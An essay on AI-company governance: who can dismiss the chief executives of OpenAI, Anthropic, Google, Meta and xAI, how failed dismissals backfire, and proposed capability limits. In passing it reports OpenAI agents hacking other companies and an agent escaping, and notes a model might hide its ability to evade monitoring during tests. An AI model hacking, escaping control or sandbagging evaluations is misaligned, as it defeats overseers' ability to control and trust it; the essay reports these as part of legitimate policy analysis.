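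The lawsuit did little to increase Musk's voting power. The restored options came from the 2018 plan, so he would have had them anyway. The board would probably also have offered him a new plan, though perhaps on less generous terms, because the old one had no targets left to meet. The clearest sign of a backfire is the barrier to lawsuits, which prevents a shareholder with nine shares from suing as Tornetta did. Tesla might eventually have reincorporated in Texas without the ruling, since its headquarters had moved there in 2021, but the ruling prompted the vote.

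### A threat or a change of rules

That route worked in days because Nvidia's shareholders faced an immediate loss. Huang didn't have to change a rule or even threaten to join a rival. But he is protected only as long as investors think his departure would be expensive. If Nvidia develops a strong successor, or if the investigation finds something that makes Huang a danger to the company's value, the same investors could demand that he go.

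A move to a friendlier jurisdiction takes much longer and needs the shareholders' consent. It would not have helped Huang in November, because the directors were deciding whether to employ him, and they may do that in either state. But once the move is made, it protects a leader even after investors' enthusiasm fades. Tesla's barrier would still apply if Musk became easy to replace, and it would protect his successor too.

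The two routes also differ because the threat of lost value discourages directors from removing a leader, while the Texas rules stop most shareholders from challenging directors' agreements with a leader. Tesla's board could still dismiss Musk if it were determined to. A small shareholder can still sue Nvidia's directors because Nvidia is still incorporated in Delaware.

When investors are afraid to refuse a leader, the leader can gain legal protections that make him harder to challenge later. Many of Tesla's shareholders had good reason to think that refusing Musk would cost them money, and in June 2024 they approved the move to Texas. Eleven months later, Tesla adopted the 3 per cent rule without a shareholder vote, under a law passed after they had approved the move. To remove the rule, shareholders will need the board to change it, or enough votes to overcome Musk's.

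## Who can remove the leaders of frontier AI developers today

Investors could vote out directors at Nvidia and Tesla, but a founder, a nonprofit or a trust often holds that power at the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

In each of the five companies below, the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. The companies differ in who can replace the board and who could pressure it into reversing a dismissal.

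| Company | Formal power to remove the chief executive | Founders' voting share | Whose cooperation a removal would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace | None in choosing directors | Staff, Microsoft and other investors, computing suppliers |
| Anthropic | The board, on which a trust elects four of seven directors | 50.1% of general votes, which elect the other three | Staff, the other founders, computing suppliers that also own shares |
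| Google | The board of its parent company, Alphabet, which the founders can replace | Just over half (Larry Page and Sergey Brin) | Both founders, leading researchers |
| Meta | The board, which Mark Zuckerberg can replace | About 60% (Zuckerberg) | Zuckerberg himself |
| xAI | The board of its owner, SpaceX, which Elon Musk can replace | Well over half (Musk) | Musk himself |

### Founders who can outvote everyone

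Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chief executive and chair. If the directors dismissed him, he could vote them out and have their successors reappoint him. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, but his job was never in serious danger.

Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which his rocket company, SpaceX, bought in February 2026. The American government has some leverage over him because it is one of SpaceX's largest customers, but it also relies on SpaceX to launch astronauts and military satellites.

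Google is different because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run it. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has few shareholder votes, so the board could dismiss him if Page and Brin agreed. Pichai could in turn dismiss Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI division, Google DeepMind. Google designs its own AI chips and makes large profits, so it is less vulnerable to pressure from suppliers and lenders than OpenAI or Anthropic. The main risk in dismissing Hassabis would be that leading researchers left with him.

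A founder nobody can dismiss is free to hold back a profitable but dangerous model, as defenders of founder control argue, but is also free to release it over everyone's objections. Investors in founder-controlled companies have done well. Technology companies that listed with unequal voting rights since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. But founders can most easily insist on extra votes when investors are desperate to buy, so these companies may have had unequal votes because they already looked promising. Returns are also a poor guide to whether a company would stop a dangerous release.

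### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can also appoint and remove every director of the company (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). After the change, Microsoft held about 27 per cent and had no right to choose directors.

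The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities, so they could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They agreed not to object in return for several promises:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
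- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but can't be a member of it.
- OpenAI must warn Delaware's attorney general before it makes major changes to its governance.

The foundation's power to replace the company's directors is weakened because many of its own directors also sit on the company's board. If the foundation had nine directors and seven sat on both boards, a majority of five would need at least three members of the board it was trying to overrule. The foundation could rarely remove the company's directors for refusing to act, because most of its own directors would be among those refusing.

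OpenAI has appointed two foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worries about the directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". One advantage of the overlap is that these directors know what the company is doing. A wholly separate foundation might depend on managers for information and end up approving whatever they proposed.

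Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who defended Nvidia's board, worries instead that directors like these may have too much power. He compared OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent board could harm its owner, Unilever, without bearing the cost. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the dispute over that board's decisions, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension investments. Fried had assumed that nobody would copy the arrangement. His objection is strongest from shareholders' point of view, but people who fear a dangerous AI release may want directors willing to cost investors money.

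### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes its five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors |
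| A | The public, founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing |

The trust has seats for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. According to Anthropic (2026), trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that this committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stock exchange rules would normally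 keep an executive off the committee, but Anthropic is exempt because a single holder, the trust, elects most of its directors.

The founders' votes don't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. They have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and together would still have 50.1 per cent of the general vote after doing so. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast that vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Their special share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

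Supporters see the trust as a way to protect Anthropic's mission from commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) called it an innovative answer to the problem of developing AI safely, though they helped design it as the company's outside lawyers. The trust has one clear advantage over OpenAI's foundation in that its trustees are separate from the directors they would have to overrule.

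Critics doubt the trustees' expertise and independence. Morley and his co-authors described them as experts in AI and ethics. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders also helped choose the first trustees, who then chose their successors.

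Directors deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive probably need independence more than technical knowledge. A former central banker can judge whether the executive lied to the board, but may need help to judge whether a model is safe.

### Changing the trust's powers

It has always been possible to override Anthropic's trust. The company described "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's 2024 charter. Changing the main clauses on the trust also required the votes of at least 75 per cent of the board.

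*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that by early October 2026 Anthropic's charter no longer let shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several share classes. The trust's own agreement was not yet public, but loops presumed it still contained a way to dissolve the trust. Anthropic published the agreement later that month with its prospectus.

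The listing introduced a special share for the founders and Class E shares for employees. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Outside investors can't overrule it without them, which protects the trust from people who only want higher profits. But this arrangement gives the deciding role to the two groups most likely to side with a popular chief executive.

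### Who can stop a model's release

At all five companies, managers normally decide whether to release a model, and the board can order them to stop. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. The safety committee can overrule that decision. That power is of little use if the committee learns of a problem only after the release, so it matters that Kolter can attend the company's board meetings.

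Anthropic's trust has no comparable power. The company's prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace those they elect. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the trust. But Frazier saw no explicit requirement in the prospectus that managers leave release decisions to the board.

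Google, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, but their own managers apply them. None of the three has an outside body that can halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Zuckerberg and Musk can overrule anyone in their companies who objects.

Governments have limited power over releases, and neither California nor New York approves models in advance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and to fine one that refuses. This power applies equally to all five companies, but it doesn't stop them from selling the model outside the EU.

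### A dismissal at OpenAI

Imagine the same situation at both companies. A week before a major release, several directors see solid evidence that the chief executive hid a failed safety test from them. They want to stop the release and dismiss him.

At OpenAI, the safety committee could act first by halting the release. Altman would keep his job for the time being, so employees would have less reason to revolt. The directors could also complete an inquiry before deciding whether to remove him, which the board did not do in 2023.

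Dismissing Altman would take a majority of the company's board. If the board refused, the foundation could in theory appoint new directors, but the overlap between the company's and foundation's boards makes that unlikely. Kolter and Christiano could press the others to act, or resign and explain why.

Altman doesn't control a block of votes, so if the board fired him again, he would still need employees and investors to rescue him. A mass move to another company is less plausible now, because OpenAI has thousands of employees instead of the 770 it had then. But a few dozen leading researchers could still find jobs elsewhere within days, and losing them might do nearly as much damage. Greg Brockman could also resign again.

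OpenAI's plan to list its shares in 2027 could give employees who expect to sell shares soon a reason to stay, but also a reason to demand that the directors end the crisis quickly. Investors could withhold the money OpenAI needs for computing power.

The attorneys general would be most useful to the board after it dismissed Altman. If his supporters demanded weaker powers for the foundation in exchange for ending the dispute, the two states could object, but they couldn't make engineers work for his successor.

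The board's chances would therefore depend heavily on whether a respected executive agreed to take over and whether employees saw the evidence. A failed safety test is easier to document than the lack of candour the board alleged in 2023. But employees might still think the test was a mistake, or that dismissal was too harsh.

### The same dismissal at Anthropic

Four of Anthropic's seven directors would have to vote to remove Dario Amodei. He and his sister sit on the board, and if all three directors in the founders' seats supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to oppose him.

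The trustees could replace a director who wavered. If they decide this by majority, as they do when they appoint new trustees, three would have to agree when four are in office. Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval, so the trust might not be able to secure its board majority by itself.

A vacancy in one of the trust's four board seats would make it harder to remove Amodei, the chief executive. One of those seats was vacant in early October, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties on the board. If the remaining directors had split three to three, Amodei would have had the deciding vote on his own dismissal unless his conflict of interest disqualified him. The trustees would therefore need to fill any vacancy first, and a sudden appointment might warn him.

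Amodei could lose his job as chief executive and stay on Anthropic's board, because the founders could keep re-electing him. His co-founders hold senior posts and could threaten to resign with him. But if leaving Anthropic also meant leaving the founders' company, their special share would end 90 days after five resignations, so they would do better to stay and use their votes.

Employees might also do better to stay. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that they lose their voting shares if they join a rival. If they and the founders can overrule the trust, they could fight the dismissal with a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave. Whether that would save Amodei's job depends on the majority required and how quickly they could hold the vote. A vote that took months would come too late to stop the dismissal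 but could still reinstate him.

Anthropic's suppliers have a lot of money at stake but little voting power. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google 13.4 per cent, all in non-voting shares. Google can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, so if customers left during a leadership crisis, that funding might shrink even if Google made no threat.

However, Anthropic's directors could afford to wait. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale held alongside it, and had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from 30 September. At that rate, the new money alone would cover its commitments for about 20 months. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion, but most fall due later.

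A fall in the share price would put less formal pressure on these directors than it did on Nvidia's, because public shareholders can't vote out anyone the trust elects. A 10 per cent fall would also cost each founder about $2 billion, since each owns about 240 million shares, worth some $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The White House might stay out of the fight or welcome Amodei's departure, since the government is still in court with Anthropic over its blacklisting.

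It is hardest to predict whether the founders would stay united. If four of the seven believed the evidence, they could cast the founders' votes against Amodei and remove him from the board. If one abstained and the others split three to three, the founders' votes would follow those of the Class A shareholders, so outside investors could help decide who filled the three seats.

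## How to design oversight that survives a failed attempt

If a director at OpenAI or Anthropic learned that the chief executive had hidden a failed safety test, they would have to decide whether to act, because a failed dismissal could leave the board weaker than before. The decision depends on the chance of success, which good preparation can raise, and the damage a failure would do, which preparation can also reduce.

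### When an attempt is worth making

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, B the benefit if it does, b the chance that a failure backfires, and H the harm from a backfire. The attempt is worth making if

p × B > (1 − p) × b × H

Suppose a successful attempt does 10 units of good, a backfire does 20 units of harm, and half of failures backfire. The average failure then does 10 units of harm, so the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is more than 50%.

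| What changes | Benefit | Chance that failure backfires | Harm | Success must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 50% | 20 | 50% |
| Success achieves more | 30 | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Failures rarely backfire | 10 | 10% | 20 | 17% |
| A backfire does more harm | 10 | 50% | 40 | 67% |

Nobody knows how often failed dismissals backfire at companies. Managers who survived shareholder campaigns in the 1980s often lost their jobs within three years, which suggests a low rate, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests a higher one. Two directors who agree that a chief executive should go could therefore disagree about whether to try. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, a director should try if they expect one failure in ten to backfire, but not if they expect half to.

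The rule measures benefits and harms against what would happen without an attempt, which may include the leader continuing to gain power. If the chief executive would otherwise fill the board with allies, removal also prevents that. The benefit might then be 15 instead of 10, which would lower the required chance of success to 40 per cent.

A board that waits can also lose its chance to act, so delay makes sense only if the board gains strength faster than the leader does. In the starting case, an attempt with a 60 per cent chance of success is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the chance falls to 40 per cent by next year, an attempt is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and the board should no longer try. If the directors instead use the year to prepare and raise the chance to 80 per cent, the attempt is worth 8 − 2 = 6.

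AI could make delay more harmful. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders who can replace people with loyal AI systems will need less human cooperation. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave to get Altman reinstated. Employees can also use that threat against a leader, but it loses its force if AI can do their work.

### Making the leader easier to replace

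Agreeing on a successor in advance makes a leader less indispensable. Nvidia had no such plan. As many as 60 people reported directly to Jensen Huang, according to Kahn, so probably few executives had run a large part of the company. Linda Ford, the governance specialist, said the episode showed "how hard it is for a board to hold its position" when a company depends on one person.

A temporary replacement can be enough, as at Boeing, HP and Uber, but it should be someone who wants the dismissal to last, unlike Mira Murati at OpenAI. Directors could ask several executives every year whether they would take over for six months in an emergency. If they ask every year, the leader won't take the question as a sign that a dismissal is coming. But a named successor has a reason to undermine the leader, and the leader has a reason to push out anyone who looks too capable.

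Staff pay could also depend less on who is in charge. The engineer in the earlier example, with a job worth 10 and an outside offer worth 7, left if she thought the chance of a mass departure was above 30 per cent. Suppose the company had already set aside a payment, worth 4 to her, that she would receive for staying six months after any change of chief executive. Staying would then be worth 10(1 − q) + 4, where q is the chance of a mass departure, so she would leave only if q were above 70 per cent.

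The money would have to sit in an independent account, because employees won't trust a promise from a company they expect to collapse. The planned share sale at OpenAI gives some reason to think such payments would help, but many people with few shares signed the letter too. The payments would also make it harder for employees to resist a board that behaved badly.

Investors and computing suppliers could promise in advance to keep funding and supplying the company for a fixed period after the board dismisses its chief executive. This would address the dependence on investors that helped defeat OpenAI's board. Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff hurt the board even more, but a promise not to hire them would be harder to arrange. Agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers can break competition law, and they take bargaining power from employees who have done nothing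 wrong.

When Uber's investors acted together against Travis Kalanick, they showed how much such support can achieve. But a supplier will want something in return for its promise, perhaps a higher price, and may try to back out if the company starts to fail. A contract with investors also would not have stopped President Trump from phoning Nvidia's directors.

### Reasons that other people can check

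Publishing the evidence against a leader lets employees judge it for themselves and can make the leader look less like a victim. The challengers had such evidence in all four removals that lasted.

AI companies pose an extra difficulty because evidence about a dangerous model may also help competitors build one. The research group METR faced this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

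A board could agree similar terms with an outside investigator before it needs one. In a crisis, the investigator could then confirm that the chief executive had hidden a failed test, while keeping the details of the test confidential. Staff would have to trust the investigator, though. Even if they did, they might still support the chief executive, as Ilya Sutskever and Murati supported Altman's return despite knowing the accusations in detail.

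Investigators will also work faster if they are already inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require such evaluators at AI companies, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

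A legal requirement to admit evaluators would matter because a company that admits them voluntarily can also send them away. Even with that requirement, evaluators who depend on managers for their next contract may hesitate to report bad news. California's legislature has passed a bill, AB 1405, that would set independence rules for AI auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for AB 1405 and for another bill that would designate organisations to carry out independent assessments.

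### Limits short of dismissal

A board can halt a model's release, take control of safety appointments from the chief executive or appoint a separate chair. These steps threaten fewer people than a dismissal, so they give staff and investors less reason to revolt. A smaller penalty is also less likely to seem out of proportion. Many Americans sympathised with Bill Clinton partly because the penalty he faced seemed excessive.

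Suppose halting a release brings a benefit of only 4, and a failed attempt has a one in four chance of backfiring, which would do harm of 4. The halt is worth trying if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. A successful halt also gives the directors time to finish an inquiry before deciding whether to go further.

The limits Nvidia introduced in November give this approach some support, because the separate chair and new compliance committee outlasted the board's retreat over Huang. It is still unknown whether they restrain him. A leader can also take a small step as a warning that a larger one is coming. In Uganda, President Obote tried to undermine Idi Amin and lost power to him. Before starting with a minor limit, a board should therefore make sure that the chief executive can't replace the directors.

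Directors could also agree in advance on a limit that takes effect after a specific event, such as a failed safety test. Nobody then has to organise a secret majority or take personal responsibility for confronting the leader. OpenAI has something similar internally. Lehane writes that its Astra model had to undergo an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as people intend, before wider internal use.

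An automatic limit works only if the tests behind it are accurate, and managers usually control those tests. The limit could also apply when it shouldn't, for example if a faulty test blocks a harmless model, so directors need a way to lift it. But if the chief executive can lift it alone, it won't constrain the company.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies adopt limits of this kind together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and suggested using it to set common limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better.

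On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

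Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that a limit based on this measure has three drawbacks.

Perplexity measures what a model learns in pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. It doesn't measure what the model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage that uses rewards to teach it to solve problems. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, using a general capability score that Anthropic calculated. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give the figures.

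| OpenAI model | Pretraining result | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training to make the figure look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

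These are good objections to a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements. Kaplan adds a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These have problems too. For example, a model good at evading monitoring might hide that ability during a test.

The speed of progress makes any fixed limit hard to choose. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. If the limit were set 0.05 below the current level, regulators would have had more than two years before models reached it at the old pace, but have about four months at the new one. The test text came from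 OpenAI's own code, so a shared limit would need a test that every company could run and none could train on.

Other fixed numbers have similar problems. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the size thresholds in state AI laws may miss some frontier models.

### Should firms set their own limits?

Companies have a reason to want shared limits, because one that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, while a pause by all of them leaves their positions unchanged. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem and reports that OpenAI's agents hacked at least two other companies in July, which Altman said forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI paused again in September after another agent escaped, at what it called "a real competitive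 cost". A company that has already put itself at a disadvantage by pausing is probably not proposing limits only for show.

Firms that write their own limits can choose ones they expect to meet, and can drop them later. At a White House lunch on 29 September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" pledge that left audits to their own boards. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the pledge gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Sending audit results to a board does little good if the board can't overrule its chief executive.

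Shared limits could also help companies avoid competing with one another. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. A capability limit only partly protects the leader, because competitors can catch up while it waits but cannot overtake it. The choice of measure can also favour one company's methods over another's, which is a reason for outsiders to choose the measure. This applies to Kaplan's suggestions as well as Pachocki's.

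OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Lehane writes that AI companies "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and calls for mandatory national requirements with independent verification. In Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of OpenAI's earlier policy ideas but pointed to its executives' involvement with Leading the Future, a campaign group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. OpenAI can best show its commitment by supporting a bill that names an enforcer and sets penalties, and by continuing to support it when the limit would delay one of its own models.

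Employees might help hold companies to their promises. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that staff, including senior executives, had asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. A board that halted a release might therefore get more support from its researchers than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. But signing a statement is easy, and some signers might still side with their chief executive in a dispute.

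### Protecting people after they lose

Directors who try to dismiss a leader and fail can lose their seats, as some did at OpenAI. A company could guarantee that directors who vote for a dismissal keep their seats for a year, unless an outside body agrees to remove them. This would prevent the leader from using a failed challenge to take immediate control of the board. The company could also promise to pay the directors' legal costs.

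Protection also makes people more willing to act. The army officer in the earlier example needed a chance of success above two in three. If his loss from failure were 10 instead of 20, he would need just over one in two. Protecting directors in the same way would encourage justified challenges, but also reckless ones. It could leave a company with a board whose members refuse to work together.

Employees who report problems need protection even when what they report is legal. In a June 2024 letter about the dangers of advanced AI, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Burga 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic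 risks. But a company can still leave critics out of meetings or close their projects, and it is hard to prove that either is retaliation.

### Regulators who can act when a board can't

A regulator depends far less on a company's employees and investors than a board does, as China's action against Jack Ma showed. A regulator with the power to halt a release could therefore still act after employees or investors had forced a board to back down.

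Stokel-Walker distinguishes the legal right to intervene from the willingness to use it. Regulators also need to know what is happening inside a company, but AI companies are "not required to make very much public", according to the legal scholar Ellen Aprill. Embedded evaluators could help if they reported to the regulator as well as the board.

The main danger is that a government will use its powers to punish a company for criticism, as a federal judge found it had done in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The opposite danger is that a leader will use them to help a friend, as in Nvidia's case, where a president helped a friend regain his post. Both are reasons not to rely on a single national regulator. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, states to be free to go further in most areas, and people to remain able to sue AI companies for harm. Courts should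 be able to review a regulator's order quickly, and the order should expire unless the regulator publishes reasons to renew it.

### The case against making removal easier

All of these proposals assume that the overseers are right, but directors, evaluators and regulators make mistakes. Sutskever's memo about Altman relied heavily on what one colleague had told him, and OpenAI's outside review concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The same preparations could also help a board dismiss a chief executive for holding back a profitable but dangerous model.

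Suppose 10 of 100 chief executives deserve dismissal. Their boards try to dismiss 8 of them, but also 9 of the other 90. If every attempt succeeded, 9 of the 17 dismissals, more than half, would be mistakes. Obstacles to removal protect those 9 as well as the 8 who should go.

The decision rule can allow for this by replacing B with the average benefit of success. If a justified dismissal brings a benefit of 10, a mistaken one does 15 worth of harm, and the overseers are right 80 per cent of the time, success is worth 8 − 3 = 5 on average. With the other figures from the starting case, an attempt needs a chance of success above two in three instead of one in two. If the overseers are right only 60 per cent of the time, success is worth 6 − 6 = 0, and the attempt isn't worth making however likely it is to succeed.

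This argument is strongest against making permanent removal easier. A board that wrongly dismisses a founder may never get the founder or the staff back, whereas after wrongly halting a release for two weeks it can apologise and let the release go ahead. So it is reasonable to let a few directors impose a short halt, but to require a completed inquiry and a larger majority for a dismissal. Halts can still do harm if directors keep renewing them, or if the delayed model would have helped fix security flaws that attackers were already using.
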